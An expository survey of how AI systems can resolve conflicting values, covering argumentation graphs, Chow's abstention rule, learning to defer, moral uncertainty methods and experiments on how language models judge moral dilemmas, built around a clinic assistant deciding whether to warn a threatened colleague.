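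A later version of the method keeps the losing rule in a reduced form, which Joyce calls curtailment. For example, Andy serves customers at the till and answers the phone whenever he isn't needed there. Curtailment would also be useful in the clinic. If warning the colleague takes priority, the assistant may tell her about the threat but must still keep everything else the patient said confidential.

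### From a conversation to a graph

All these methods start from arguments and attacks that someone has already written down. Experts write the care robot's rules by hand. Jiminy's parties supply theirs in advance, so they have to foresee the situations in which the device will need them. In one method Liao and colleagues describe, each party gets a table of situations and marks what the device should do in each.

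Hand-written rules can omit important considerations. The patient in the medication example has reduced mental capacity, which the system uses only to raise the estimated risk. A doctor would also ask whether the patient was able to make the decision, because the refusal might count for much less if they weren't. The rules contain no argument about this ability, so the refusal keeps its full weight of 9.

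Members of the public can also supply arguments if the format is simple enough. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe Parmenides, a website for debating government policies, which people have used to discuss fox hunting, speed cameras and the 2003 war in Iraq. It breaks the case for a policy into the circumstances, the action, its consequences and the value it promotes. Visitors say which parts they reject, and the program turns their answers into a graph. A minister can then see whether people dispute the facts or don't share the value. But someone has to write the original justification in this structure, and patients who message a clinic don't fill in such forms.

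A language model could draft the graph from the messages. A designer should not judge the draft only by the share of attacks the model gets right, because even a small graph has many possible attacks. Three arguments have six between them, and ten have 90. If a model judged each possible attack correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole graph right about 74% of the time with three arguments and about 1% of the time with ten.

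Only some errors change the result, though. In the graph with J, K and W, the correct attacks are J on W, and K and W on each other. If the model misses either attack between K and W, the grounded extension is still {J, K}. The extension changes if the model misses J's attack on W, or adds an attack from W to J, from K to J or from J to K. Four of the six possible single errors thus affect the result. A program can find these four by adding or removing one attack at a time, and a person can then check only those. This test cannot detect an argument that the model left out, such as a doubt about the patient's capacity.

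### Who sets the ranking?

In a medical system that Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe, separate programs argue about a drug from the standpoints of treatment, safety, efficacy and cost. A central program then decides between them using a ranking that follows the health authority's current policy, so the ranking comes from an identifiable body that can change it. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has given Jiminy its rules for ranking the parties, but they prevent a party from using its own disputed opinion to move itself up the ranking.

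Many researchers propose combining the views of everyone affected rather than leaving the ranking to one body. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice elsewhere, a point they credit to Seth Baum. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

A majority vote on the clinic's values shows why the procedure matters. Let P be the argument for leaving the matter to the police, which promotes respect for the law, and suppose that K, W and P all attack one another. Three parties rank the values:

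| Party | Ranking | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Trust, safety, law | K |
| Colleague | Safety, law, trust | W |
| Regulator | Law, trust, safety | P |

Two of the three parties put trust above safety, two put safety above law, and two put law above trust. The majority's preferences form a circle, so they are not a ranking and do not define an audience. If the program deletes attacks according to these preferences anyway, K attacks W, W attacks P and P attacks K, the same circle as in the example of the three witnesses. The only preferred extension is empty, so the vote produces no verdict, even though each party had one. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings, including majority voting, can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

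Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be left to the individual. If someone objects to nudity, their phone should be able to block it whatever other people think. In public systems, a doctor or an elected representative might have a similar power over certain decisions. Under this condition, the patient has a strong claim to decide who sees his medical history, but a much weaker claim to decide whether the colleague learns of a threat against her, because her safety is also at stake.

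The choice of which parties to consult can determine the outcome before anyone votes. The colleague may be neither a patient of the clinic nor a user of the assistant. If the clinic consults only patients, and they all rank trust first, the assistant will keep the confidence, and the procedure will look fair to everyone who took part.

Baum and Slavkovik want systems to state their assumptions and remain open to challenge and revision. They do not conclude that developers should stop consulting people. Making the choice in advance can also improve it. If a clinic publishes its ranking before any threat arises, it cannot tailor the ranking to a particular patient, and the people affected can object before it is applied.

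The objection is also weaker when an argument is objectively acceptable. Once the clinic knows that the patient was joking, every ranking leads to the same verdict, so nobody has to rank trust against safety. If he was serious, somebody has to choose the ranking, and the assistant should tell the doctor whose ranking it used.

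## The cost of a wrong verdict and the cost of giving none

If the clinic's patient was serious, the assistant may choose wrongly between keeping his confidence and protecting his colleague. It can avoid that risk by handing the question to the duty doctor, but this takes up her time and delays any warning. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the risk of a wrong choice against the doctor's time and the delay.

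### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it has an expected cost of

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

Abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth is, so the system should abstain when the chance of error, 1 − *p*, is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead it to answer. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the system never needs to abstain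 when *c* is 0.5 or more.

Exam scoring gives the same rule. In the version used by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*)λ is at least 0, which means that *p* is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but that penalty gives a threshold of about 0.67.)

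Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for that case, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost unless abstaining costs less.

### The clinic's costs

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that warning the colleague is right. The loss is 1 for a wrong warning, 10 for wrongful silence, and 0.2 for consulting the doctor. Assume for now that the doctor answers immediately and is always right.

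| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Warn the colleague | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Stay silent | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Consult the doctor | 0.2 |

The assistant should defer to the doctor. But suppose that, if a warning is needed, the patient has a 1 in 10 chance of hurting the colleague before the doctor answers. Consulting then costs 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, three times the cost of warning, so the assistant should warn the colleague itself. Even a 1 in 70 chance would raise the cost of consulting to 0.3, the same as warning.

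The best option also depends on how likely it is that a warning is right:

| | Stay silent | Consult | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor answers immediately | Below 2% | 2% to 80% | Above 80% |
| One in ten chance that harm comes first | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 40% | Above 40% |

Using the simple form of Chow's rule here would be a serious mistake. If a warning had a 10% chance of being right, silence would have only a 0.1 chance of error. That is below 0.2, so under the simple rule the assistant would stay silent. But silence would have an expected cost of 1, five times the cost of asking the doctor.

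### Error rates and the share of questions answered

Franc and colleagues note that designers may struggle to assign a loss to abstaining, for example when the losses from errors and abstentions are in different units. Selective prediction avoids the need to do so by using coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and risk, which is the error rate among those answers. A designer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some threshold.

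A target for risk therefore implies a judgment about how bad abstaining is compared with making an error. Suppose an assistant's questions fall into four equal groups, with error rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. If it answers only the first two groups, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 3%. If it also answers the third, coverage rises to 75% and risk to about 8.7%. A clinic that allows a risk of at most 3% is acting as if abstaining were between 0.05 and 0.2 times as bad as an error, even if nobody chose that ratio.

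Neither coverage (the share of questions a model answers) nor accuracy on those answers is enough by itself to judge how well a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones. Researchers have to compare the two at the same coverage to find out which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

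Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare models trained to abstain with models whose answers pass through a separate confidence threshold. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. One of the trained systems, TruthRL, made fewer errors than a threshold applied to the same model without the training, mainly because the training had improved its answers. The strongest threshold was just as good at picking out wrong answers, since about 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, the same share as for TruthRL.

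Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and added a threshold for abstaining based on the models' internal activity. At matched coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The whole advantage came from the one reasoning model, and the error rate was slightly higher on the other two. If the danger to the colleague becomes more urgent, a designer can also adjust a separate threshold without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

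The threshold works only as well as the confidence score it uses. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having a 7-billion-parameter model check its own answers to school science questions raised the share it could answer at a 10% error rate from under 1% to 46%. On questions about common misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, and a simpler score based on the probability of the answer's words did better. Calibration also may not carry over to new questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. With a required confidence of 0.75, it scored worse than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain". A clinic would therefore need to calibrate its assistant on its own cases. Stating the costs in the prompt is not a reliable substitute, because this often doesn't change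 how language models respond.

### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, but if a person then answers the question, they may be wrong too. In "learning to defer", a system learns both to answer and to predict when an expert would do better. If all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to answer that question correctly.

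The doctor's errors could easily change the result in the clinic. Suppose she fails to order a warning in 2% of the cases that need one. Consulting her then has a cost of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.34, compared with 0.3 for warning the colleague directly, so the assistant should warn directly. Unnecessary warnings matter much less. If she ordered one in a third of the cases where silence was right, and made no other errors, the cost of consulting her would only rise to 0.3, the same as warning directly. The clinic therefore needs to know how often she makes each kind of error.

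An expert's error rate may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the expert's recent record to decide when to defer. On a set of everyday images, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, and it also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were mostly simulated. When Mou and colleagues replayed real annotators' answers to the everyday images, the gains were similar, though there was too little data to confirm the gain for one of the three annotators.

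Such a system learns about the expert only from the questions it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Someone also has to verify the expert's answers afterwards. That is feasible for many X-rays, but it is unclear who could verify whether breaking a promise was right.

### Why the rule fits normative questions badly

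The figure of 0.7 combines answers to two questions. The first is whether the patient will hurt his colleague if nobody warns her. The clinic could compare such forecasts with what later happens, although if a warning works, the clinic may not learn whether it was needed. The second is whether that danger justifies breaking the promise, and the clinic has no record of correct answers to check its judgment against.

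It could ask a panel of ten doctors and ethicists instead, and train the assistant to predict their verdicts. If seven favour a warning, that share, 0.7, may differ from the probability that a warning is right. An assistant could predict the panel perfectly and still share its mistakes. Similarly, a designer who scores the assistant against the doctor's own verdicts assumes that the doctor is never wrong.

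The calculation also assumes that exactly one option is right. If both are permissible, neither is an error, and in a moral dilemma both are wrong. Suppose the assistant assigns a 50% chance that only warning is right, 20% that only silence is right, and 30% that the case is a dilemma. Warning then has a 50% chance of being wrong. The doctor can help if only silence is right, but she can't help in a dilemma because there is no right option for her to find.

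The costs are as open to dispute as the verdict. The designer has already given safety more weight than confidentiality by making wrongful silence ten times as costly as a wrong warning. The patient might reply that a wrong warning could lose him his job and should cost 5. If the chance of harm during the wait is one in ten, warning the colleague would then cost 1.5 and consulting the doctor would still cost 0.9, so the assistant should consult the doctor, whereas at the original costs it should warn the colleague. An assistant therefore cannot stay neutral between the two people by asking only whether to abstain, because the answer depends on the values they disagree about.

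Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose that a system should first ask whether better measurement would remove a conflict. If it would, engineers should improve the measurements. If not, the system should apply an explicit policy set by its governing body. Chow's rule suits the first kind of conflict. For the second, the calculation can still show how much the dispute about costs matters. In the clinic, the assistant could tell the doctor that the assistant should wait if a wrong warning costs more than 3, and otherwise warn the colleague.

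### Spreading credence over moral theories

The main rival approach treats disagreement about values as another kind of uncertainty. A person may be unsure which moral theory is correct, just as they may be unsure whether it will rain. Their credence in each theory is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and their credences in all the theories add up to 1. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) develops a framework in which every option has a "choiceworthiness" score under each theory, which measures how strongly the theory favours that option.

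Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts promises first and 0.4 in one that puts preventing harm first. These numbers are invented for illustration. The assistant could also give the colleague a partial warning by telling her to stay at home today without saying why.

| Option | Promise theory (0.6) | Harm theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
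| Partial warning | 7 | 24 | 13.8 |
| Full warning | 0 | 30 | 12.0 |

The best-known method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. Here it picks the partial warning, which neither theory ranks first.

A second method is to follow the likeliest theory. The assistant would follow the promise theory and stay silent, however wrong silence was under the harm theory. This method doesn't require comparing scores between theories, but its result depends on how the designer counts the theories. If the designer split the promise theory into two slightly different versions with credences of 0.3 each, the harm theory would become the likeliest and the assistant would give a full warning, even though the total credence in the promise theory had not changed.

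A third method is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Bostrom (2009) proposed it as a metaphor and called it "a bit under-determined", since the result depends on how the delegates bargain and vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. In the clinic, if each side voted for its favourite, there would be a 60% chance of silence and a 40% chance of a full warning. That gamble is worth 6 to the promise theory's delegates and 12 to the harm theory's. The partial warning is worth 7 and 24 to them respectively, so both would gain by agreeing to it. Under a simple majority vote, the promise theory's delegates could impose silence without bargaining.

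### Comparing scores between theories

The first objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that nothing fixes a common scale across theories. If we divide all the harm theory's scores by ten, their order and proportions stay the same. But a partial warning now has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.16 and silence still has 6, so the assistant stays silent. To choose between the two scales, a designer has to compare how bad a broken promise is under one theory with how bad an injury is under another, and it is unclear what could make such a comparison correct. Some theories also provide no numbers. For example, a theory that simply forbids breaking promises may include no measure of how much worse one breach is than another.

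Hughes and Nguyen suggest rescaling each theory's scores so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the clinic, silence then scores 0.60, the partial warning 0.74 and the full warning 0.40, so the partial warning still scores highest. However, rescaling assumes that the stakes of every choice are equally high under every theory, even if the options are almost equally good under one of them.

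Rescaling also makes the choice depend on options that the assistant would never take. Suppose it could also give the patient his colleague's home address. This option scores −270 on the harm theory and 5 on the promise theory. On the harm theory's new scale, the other three options are close together, at 0.90 for silence, 0.98 for a partial warning and 1 for a full one. Silence now has a total of 0.96 and the partial warning about 0.81, so the assistant stays silent because of an option that it still rejects. Hughes and Nguyen's hard constraints would prevent this if they excluded the address before the rescaling, but a less harmful option that passed the constraints could have a similar effect.

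### Fanaticism

The second objection, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that a very improbable theory can determine the choice if its scores are extreme enough. Suppose the assistant moves 1% of its credence from the promise theory to an absolutist theory that gives any breach of confidence a score of −10,000. That theory alone takes 100 points off both kinds of warning, so the assistant stays silent. Even a credence of 0.1% would take off 10 points, enough to make silence the best option.

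Following the most likely theory avoids fanaticism. Rescaling limits it, because a theory with a credence of 1% can then change an option's total by at most 0.01. A parliament also limits it, because such a theory would have only 1% of the delegates. But a system that uses these methods can ignore a warning it should heed. A 1% chance of a serious accident is often a good reason to change a plan, and someone who thinks moral uncertainty works the same way will want a small credence in a very serious wrong to matter. It is difficult to give that credence weight without letting the most extreme theory control the decision.

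### When every theory prefers the other option

Credences may also depend on context. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a system should trust a theory less when it cannot apply the theory reliably. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

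To prefer the left room, the robot has to forecast how long the blockade will last, which it cannot do well with limited time and computing power. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, separately for each room, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

In the case that matters most, both theories prefer the left room. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism is unreliable for both rooms, so its factor is 0.1 for each. Two-level utilitarianism is also unreliable for the left room, but it has a clear rule about saving lives that covers the right room, so its factors are 0.1 for the left and 1 for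 the right.

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot chooses the right room, although both theories give the left room a higher score. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that any method of combining theories can violate the principle if the method responds to credences in a certain way and the context can change those credences freely.

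Szabo and Modgil regard the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds in every group but reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, even though each department admitted a larger share of women, because more of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that the violation is not a defect and that methods that ignore context are too limited.

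The analogy is doubtful, because the robot's result depends on where a theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room still scores 1 point higher under that theory. But the left room's total is now 1 and the right room's is 0, so the robot chooses the left room. If the robot had the same credences for both rooms, subtracting 3 would lower both totals equally and its choice would stay the same. The Berkeley figures are counts of applicants and admissions, so they have a natural zero.

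Szabo and Modgil correctly say that the robot should not rely heavily on its forecast about the blockade. But a poor forecast leaves the robot uncertain about the facts, and it gives no reason to think act utilitarianism is more likely to be true of one room than of the other. The robot could instead lower the left room's score under each theory to reflect the chance that the blockade will soon end. The right room might then score higher under both theories, and the robot could choose it without overruling them.

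### Room for abstaining

Maximising expected choiceworthiness nearly always yields a verdict, because exact ties are rare. A designer can still allow deferral by adding it as an option to be scored under each theory. Suppose consulting the doctor scores 9.5 under the promise theory, because the doctor also has to keep the patient's confidence, and 21 under the harm theory. The total is 14.1, slightly more than the 13.8 for a partial warning, so the assistant defers. If a longer wait lowered the score under the harm theory to 20, the total would be 13.7 and the assistant would give the partial warning. The designer can therefore set the penalty for waiting separately under each theory, without the single agreed penalty that Chow's rule requires. But the designer still needs a common scale, and someone has to set the credences.

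The assistant can also check how much the credences matter. If it cannot consult anyone, the partial warning has the highest total when the credence in the promise theory is between about 0.46 and 0.89, so the choice is fairly stable at 0.6. Hughes and Nguyen propose that when small changes in the weights or credences would change the choice, the system should treat the options as incommensurable, disclose that the choice is indeterminate, and offer a short list of options or refer the question to someone else. Their proposal is untested, and "incommensurable" seems to be the wrong label. At a credence of 0.46, the partial and full warnings have nearly equal totals, but a small improvement to either would make it the better one, which is not true of incommensurable options. Consulting someone may still be sensible, because nobody can set a credence precisely enough to distinguish 0.45 from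 0.47.

If the assistant follows the most likely theory, it has no verdict when that theory gives none or when two theories tie for most likely. A designer could let it abstain more often by applying Chow's rule to the theories. If its credence in the promise theory is 0.6, the chance of error is 0.4, so it should abstain if abstaining is less than 0.4 times as bad as an error. The designer should add up the credences of all the theories that recommend the same option, so that splitting a theory in two doesn't change the result. This rule still treats a mistake as equally serious under every theory.

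A parliament could vote to refer the question to the doctor. Proportional chances voting always produces a result, if only by lottery. If the designer instead requires the delegates to agree, they may deadlock, and the designer has to decide what the assistant does in that case. If the assistant stays silent by default, the promise theory's delegates can get the outcome they like best by refusing every compromise.

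## How language models respond when values conflict

A language model can give a verdict without explicit weights, priorities or credences. Its developer describes the desired behaviour in ordinary prose and trains the model to follow the description. Researchers then have to find out by experiment what the model does when two values in the description conflict.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

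The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, with five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

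In the clinic, faithfulness to the patient and the clinic supports keeping the confidence, while harm minimisation supports warning the colleague. OpenAI's Model Spec has a chain of command for conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, gives an example in which both instructions come from the same user, who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model orders the cake if the user says they are overriding the earlier instruction, and otherwise checks with them first.

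The chain of command ranks the people who give instructions, not the values at stake. That is enough to resolve the lava cake case. In the clinic case, the developer and the user both want silence, and the colleague isn't in the chain. Her safety and the patient's privacy count only through the Spec's own principles. thezvi reports that the new version's description of the top level of rules puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information and less on preventing physical harm, and considers this a bad change. Both concerns still appear at that level, so the levels alone cannot determine which takes priority.

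The Spec's default on contested public questions is objectivity. In one of its examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits deference to government agencies. The model should report what supporters and critics say without slanting the answer towards the user's party. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Reporting both sides is abstention in the narrow sense if the model could have said which side was right.

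For personal choices, the user decides how to rank the conflicting values. If someone comparing job offers has previously said that predictable hours matter to them, the model may use that priority if it states this assumption and lets them correct it. The model may also tell a user that they could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision.

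In March 2026, before the revision, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained the reasoning behind the chain of command. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Baum and Slavkovik's objection to voting procedures applies here too, because letting developers and users decide is itself a moral choice. In the clinic, that choice favours the two parties who want silence.

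Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules of action, according to thezvi. Outsiders can use a rule to predict which instruction will prevail. If a developer relies on character instead, outsiders have to learn from the model's behaviour how it resolves conflicts. The difference is one of degree, though, because OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

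thezvi's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in a hard case. In one, the model is ordering a pad Thai and notices an old order that mentioned a severe peanut allergy. It should ask the user before ordering. Few people would disagree, whereas the clinic's case would force OpenAI to say how much danger justifies breaking a promise.

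CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The experiments below show how older models from several developers handled conflicts in practice, so they cannot show whether the October revision changed anything.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, with nine pairs differing in just one of these and five in at least two.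 Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

The models mostly agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured those with more, but only when nothing else differed. When age or drinking also differed, the choices of GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models no longer matched people's because they gave dependants a different weight.

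About 17% of the human answers differed from the most common choice. Among the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.24% (2 of 840 answers) for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% (52 of 840) for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models' nearly deterministic answers hide reasonable disagreement.

The comparison needs care because the 17% measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have felt certain. Running one model sixty times is more like asking one person sixty times, and that person might also give nearly the same answer every time. The finding matters more for how hospitals would use such a model. Doctors would sometimes disagree about a pair of patients and might then discuss it, but if every hospital consulted Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all would get the same answer, with no sign that anyone might object.

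Another experiment measured indecision more directly by adding a third option, such as flipping a coin. Earlier studies of people deciding who should receive a kidney had found widespread hesitation, even in tightly controlled experiments. The models rarely took the third option and were much less indecisive than people.

Someone who recommends flipping a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney has judged that either may have it and has picked a fair way to choose, so they haven't abstained. The recommendation also doesn't show why the choice was hard. A researcher could apply the small improvement test by making one patient a year younger, but if people still wanted to flip the coin, that would only be evidence that the patients' claims weren't exactly equal.

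Dickerson and colleagues then trained models on a small number of human decisions, adjusting a small part of each model. The models' choices moved closer to people's and they expressed indecision more often, but their indecision still did not follow the human pattern. For an assistant, the pattern matters more than the rate. Suppose people want a coin flip for 40% of hard pairs and 4% of easy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that asks for a coin flip 22% of the time on both kinds has the right overall rate, but a doctor cannot use its requests to identify the hard pairs.

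### The same dispute told differently

A model's firm answer is useful only if it depends on the facts of the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (March 2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B to judge 2,939 disputes posted on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" between January and March 2025. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information.

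The researchers first asked each model about the same text several times. They measured the spread of its verdicts on a scale from 0, where every answer is the same, to 1, where the five verdicts are equally common. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen2.5 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. A single dissenting answer out of 15 gives about 0.15, so even DeepSeek V3 usually repeated its verdict.

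Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the disputes while keeping the central conflict. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: the same text again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail changed, or a sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| Retold in the first or third person, without the forum's vocabulary | 24.3% |

Trivial edits therefore changed the models' judgements little more than their ordinary inconsistency did, but retelling the story changed them a lot. Some of that change may be legitimate. The first-person version ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's question, and someone can be partly at fault for a quarrel without behaving like an asshole. The third-person version also replaces a person asking for judgement with "the main person" in a story.

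The researchers also added short remarks meant to sway the model. Models blamed the narrator more when the narrator mentioned having reacted this way before, or said that most people considered it an overreaction. Narrators who said they had done nothing wrong were often blamed more too. The remark about earlier reactions is evidence of a pattern, and a careful human judge might also take it into account. Claiming innocence adds no facts, so a verdict that changes because of it is harder to defend.

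Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous disputes, especially those where the model had blamed no one. The models' inconsistency also predicted which verdicts would change, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71. A developer can therefore test an assistant by asking it the same question five times. If its verdicts differ, they will probably also depend on how the user tells the story, and the assistant should not present them as settled. Consistent answers don't show that a verdict is stable, though, because in 37.9% of the disputes the verdict withstood trivial edits but flipped when Gemini changed the point of view.

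The verdict depended even more on how the researchers asked for it. They presented 1,200 of the original and rewritten disputes to each model in three ways. They asked the model to explain itself before giving a verdict, put the instructions in a separate system message, or gave it only the story. The first two methods produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases, and all three did in 35.7%.

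The second figure probably exaggerates the instability. A program sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and when two people did the same for 100 replies chosen to include many ambiguous ones, they agreed on only 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. The sample was also split equally among the four kinds of blame, so a quarter of it was no-fault disputes, where verdicts flip most easily. The 67.6% figure doesn't depend on this sorting and is still far below what the models' ordinary inconsistency would produce.

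The free-form replies also show that a test's format can suppress abstention. The structured prompts included a label for missing information, but the models did not reliably use it, and replies without a verdict came mainly from the version with no instructions. A researcher who used only the structured prompts might conclude that these models almost never decline to judge, though they sometimes do when given only the raw story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also point out that a model in these tests cannot ask the narrator anything, so it has to judge the dispute as told. In the clinic, the assistant could ask the patient what he meant.

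### An unrelated story before the question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. They left the moral question unchanged and put an unrelated text before it, such as a description of a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell.

Each question in one set offered two actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In another 680, both actions broke some moral rule, as when a family member asks for help to die. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the action that followed the relevant rule. Unpleasant texts generally lowered this probability, by over 30% on average for Llama 3.2 3B in the clear cases.

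Every kind of text lowered Llama's probability, even the pleasant ones, so much of that drop was not due to unpleasantness. Llama seems to have had trouble with extra text of any kind. In the clear cases, no model's average differed by much more than 10% between unpleasant and neutral texts. GPT-4.1 was steadier, with no statistically significant shift in the ambiguous cases or when it judged 500 everyday actions or 250 Reddit disputes. These results are therefore more informative about very small models than about the ones most people use.

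The measure also differs from the one in the Reddit study. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 95% to 65%, a program that always picks the more likely answer would still choose to help. The drop would matter if the program sampled its answers, because it would then choose to drive on about a third of the time.

### A model that has to act

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) casts 12 models as androids who have to act, rather than judge someone else as in the Reddit disputes. It begins with three short problems. In the first, the model can sacrifice an android to save a human. In the second, it must choose between an android and information that could save a human. In the third, it can obtain such information only by shooting another android. The table gives the share of 118 answers in which each model put human interests first.

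| Model | Android or human | Android or information | Shoot for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 38.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 28.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 100% | 57.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 98.3% | 100% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 22.9% |
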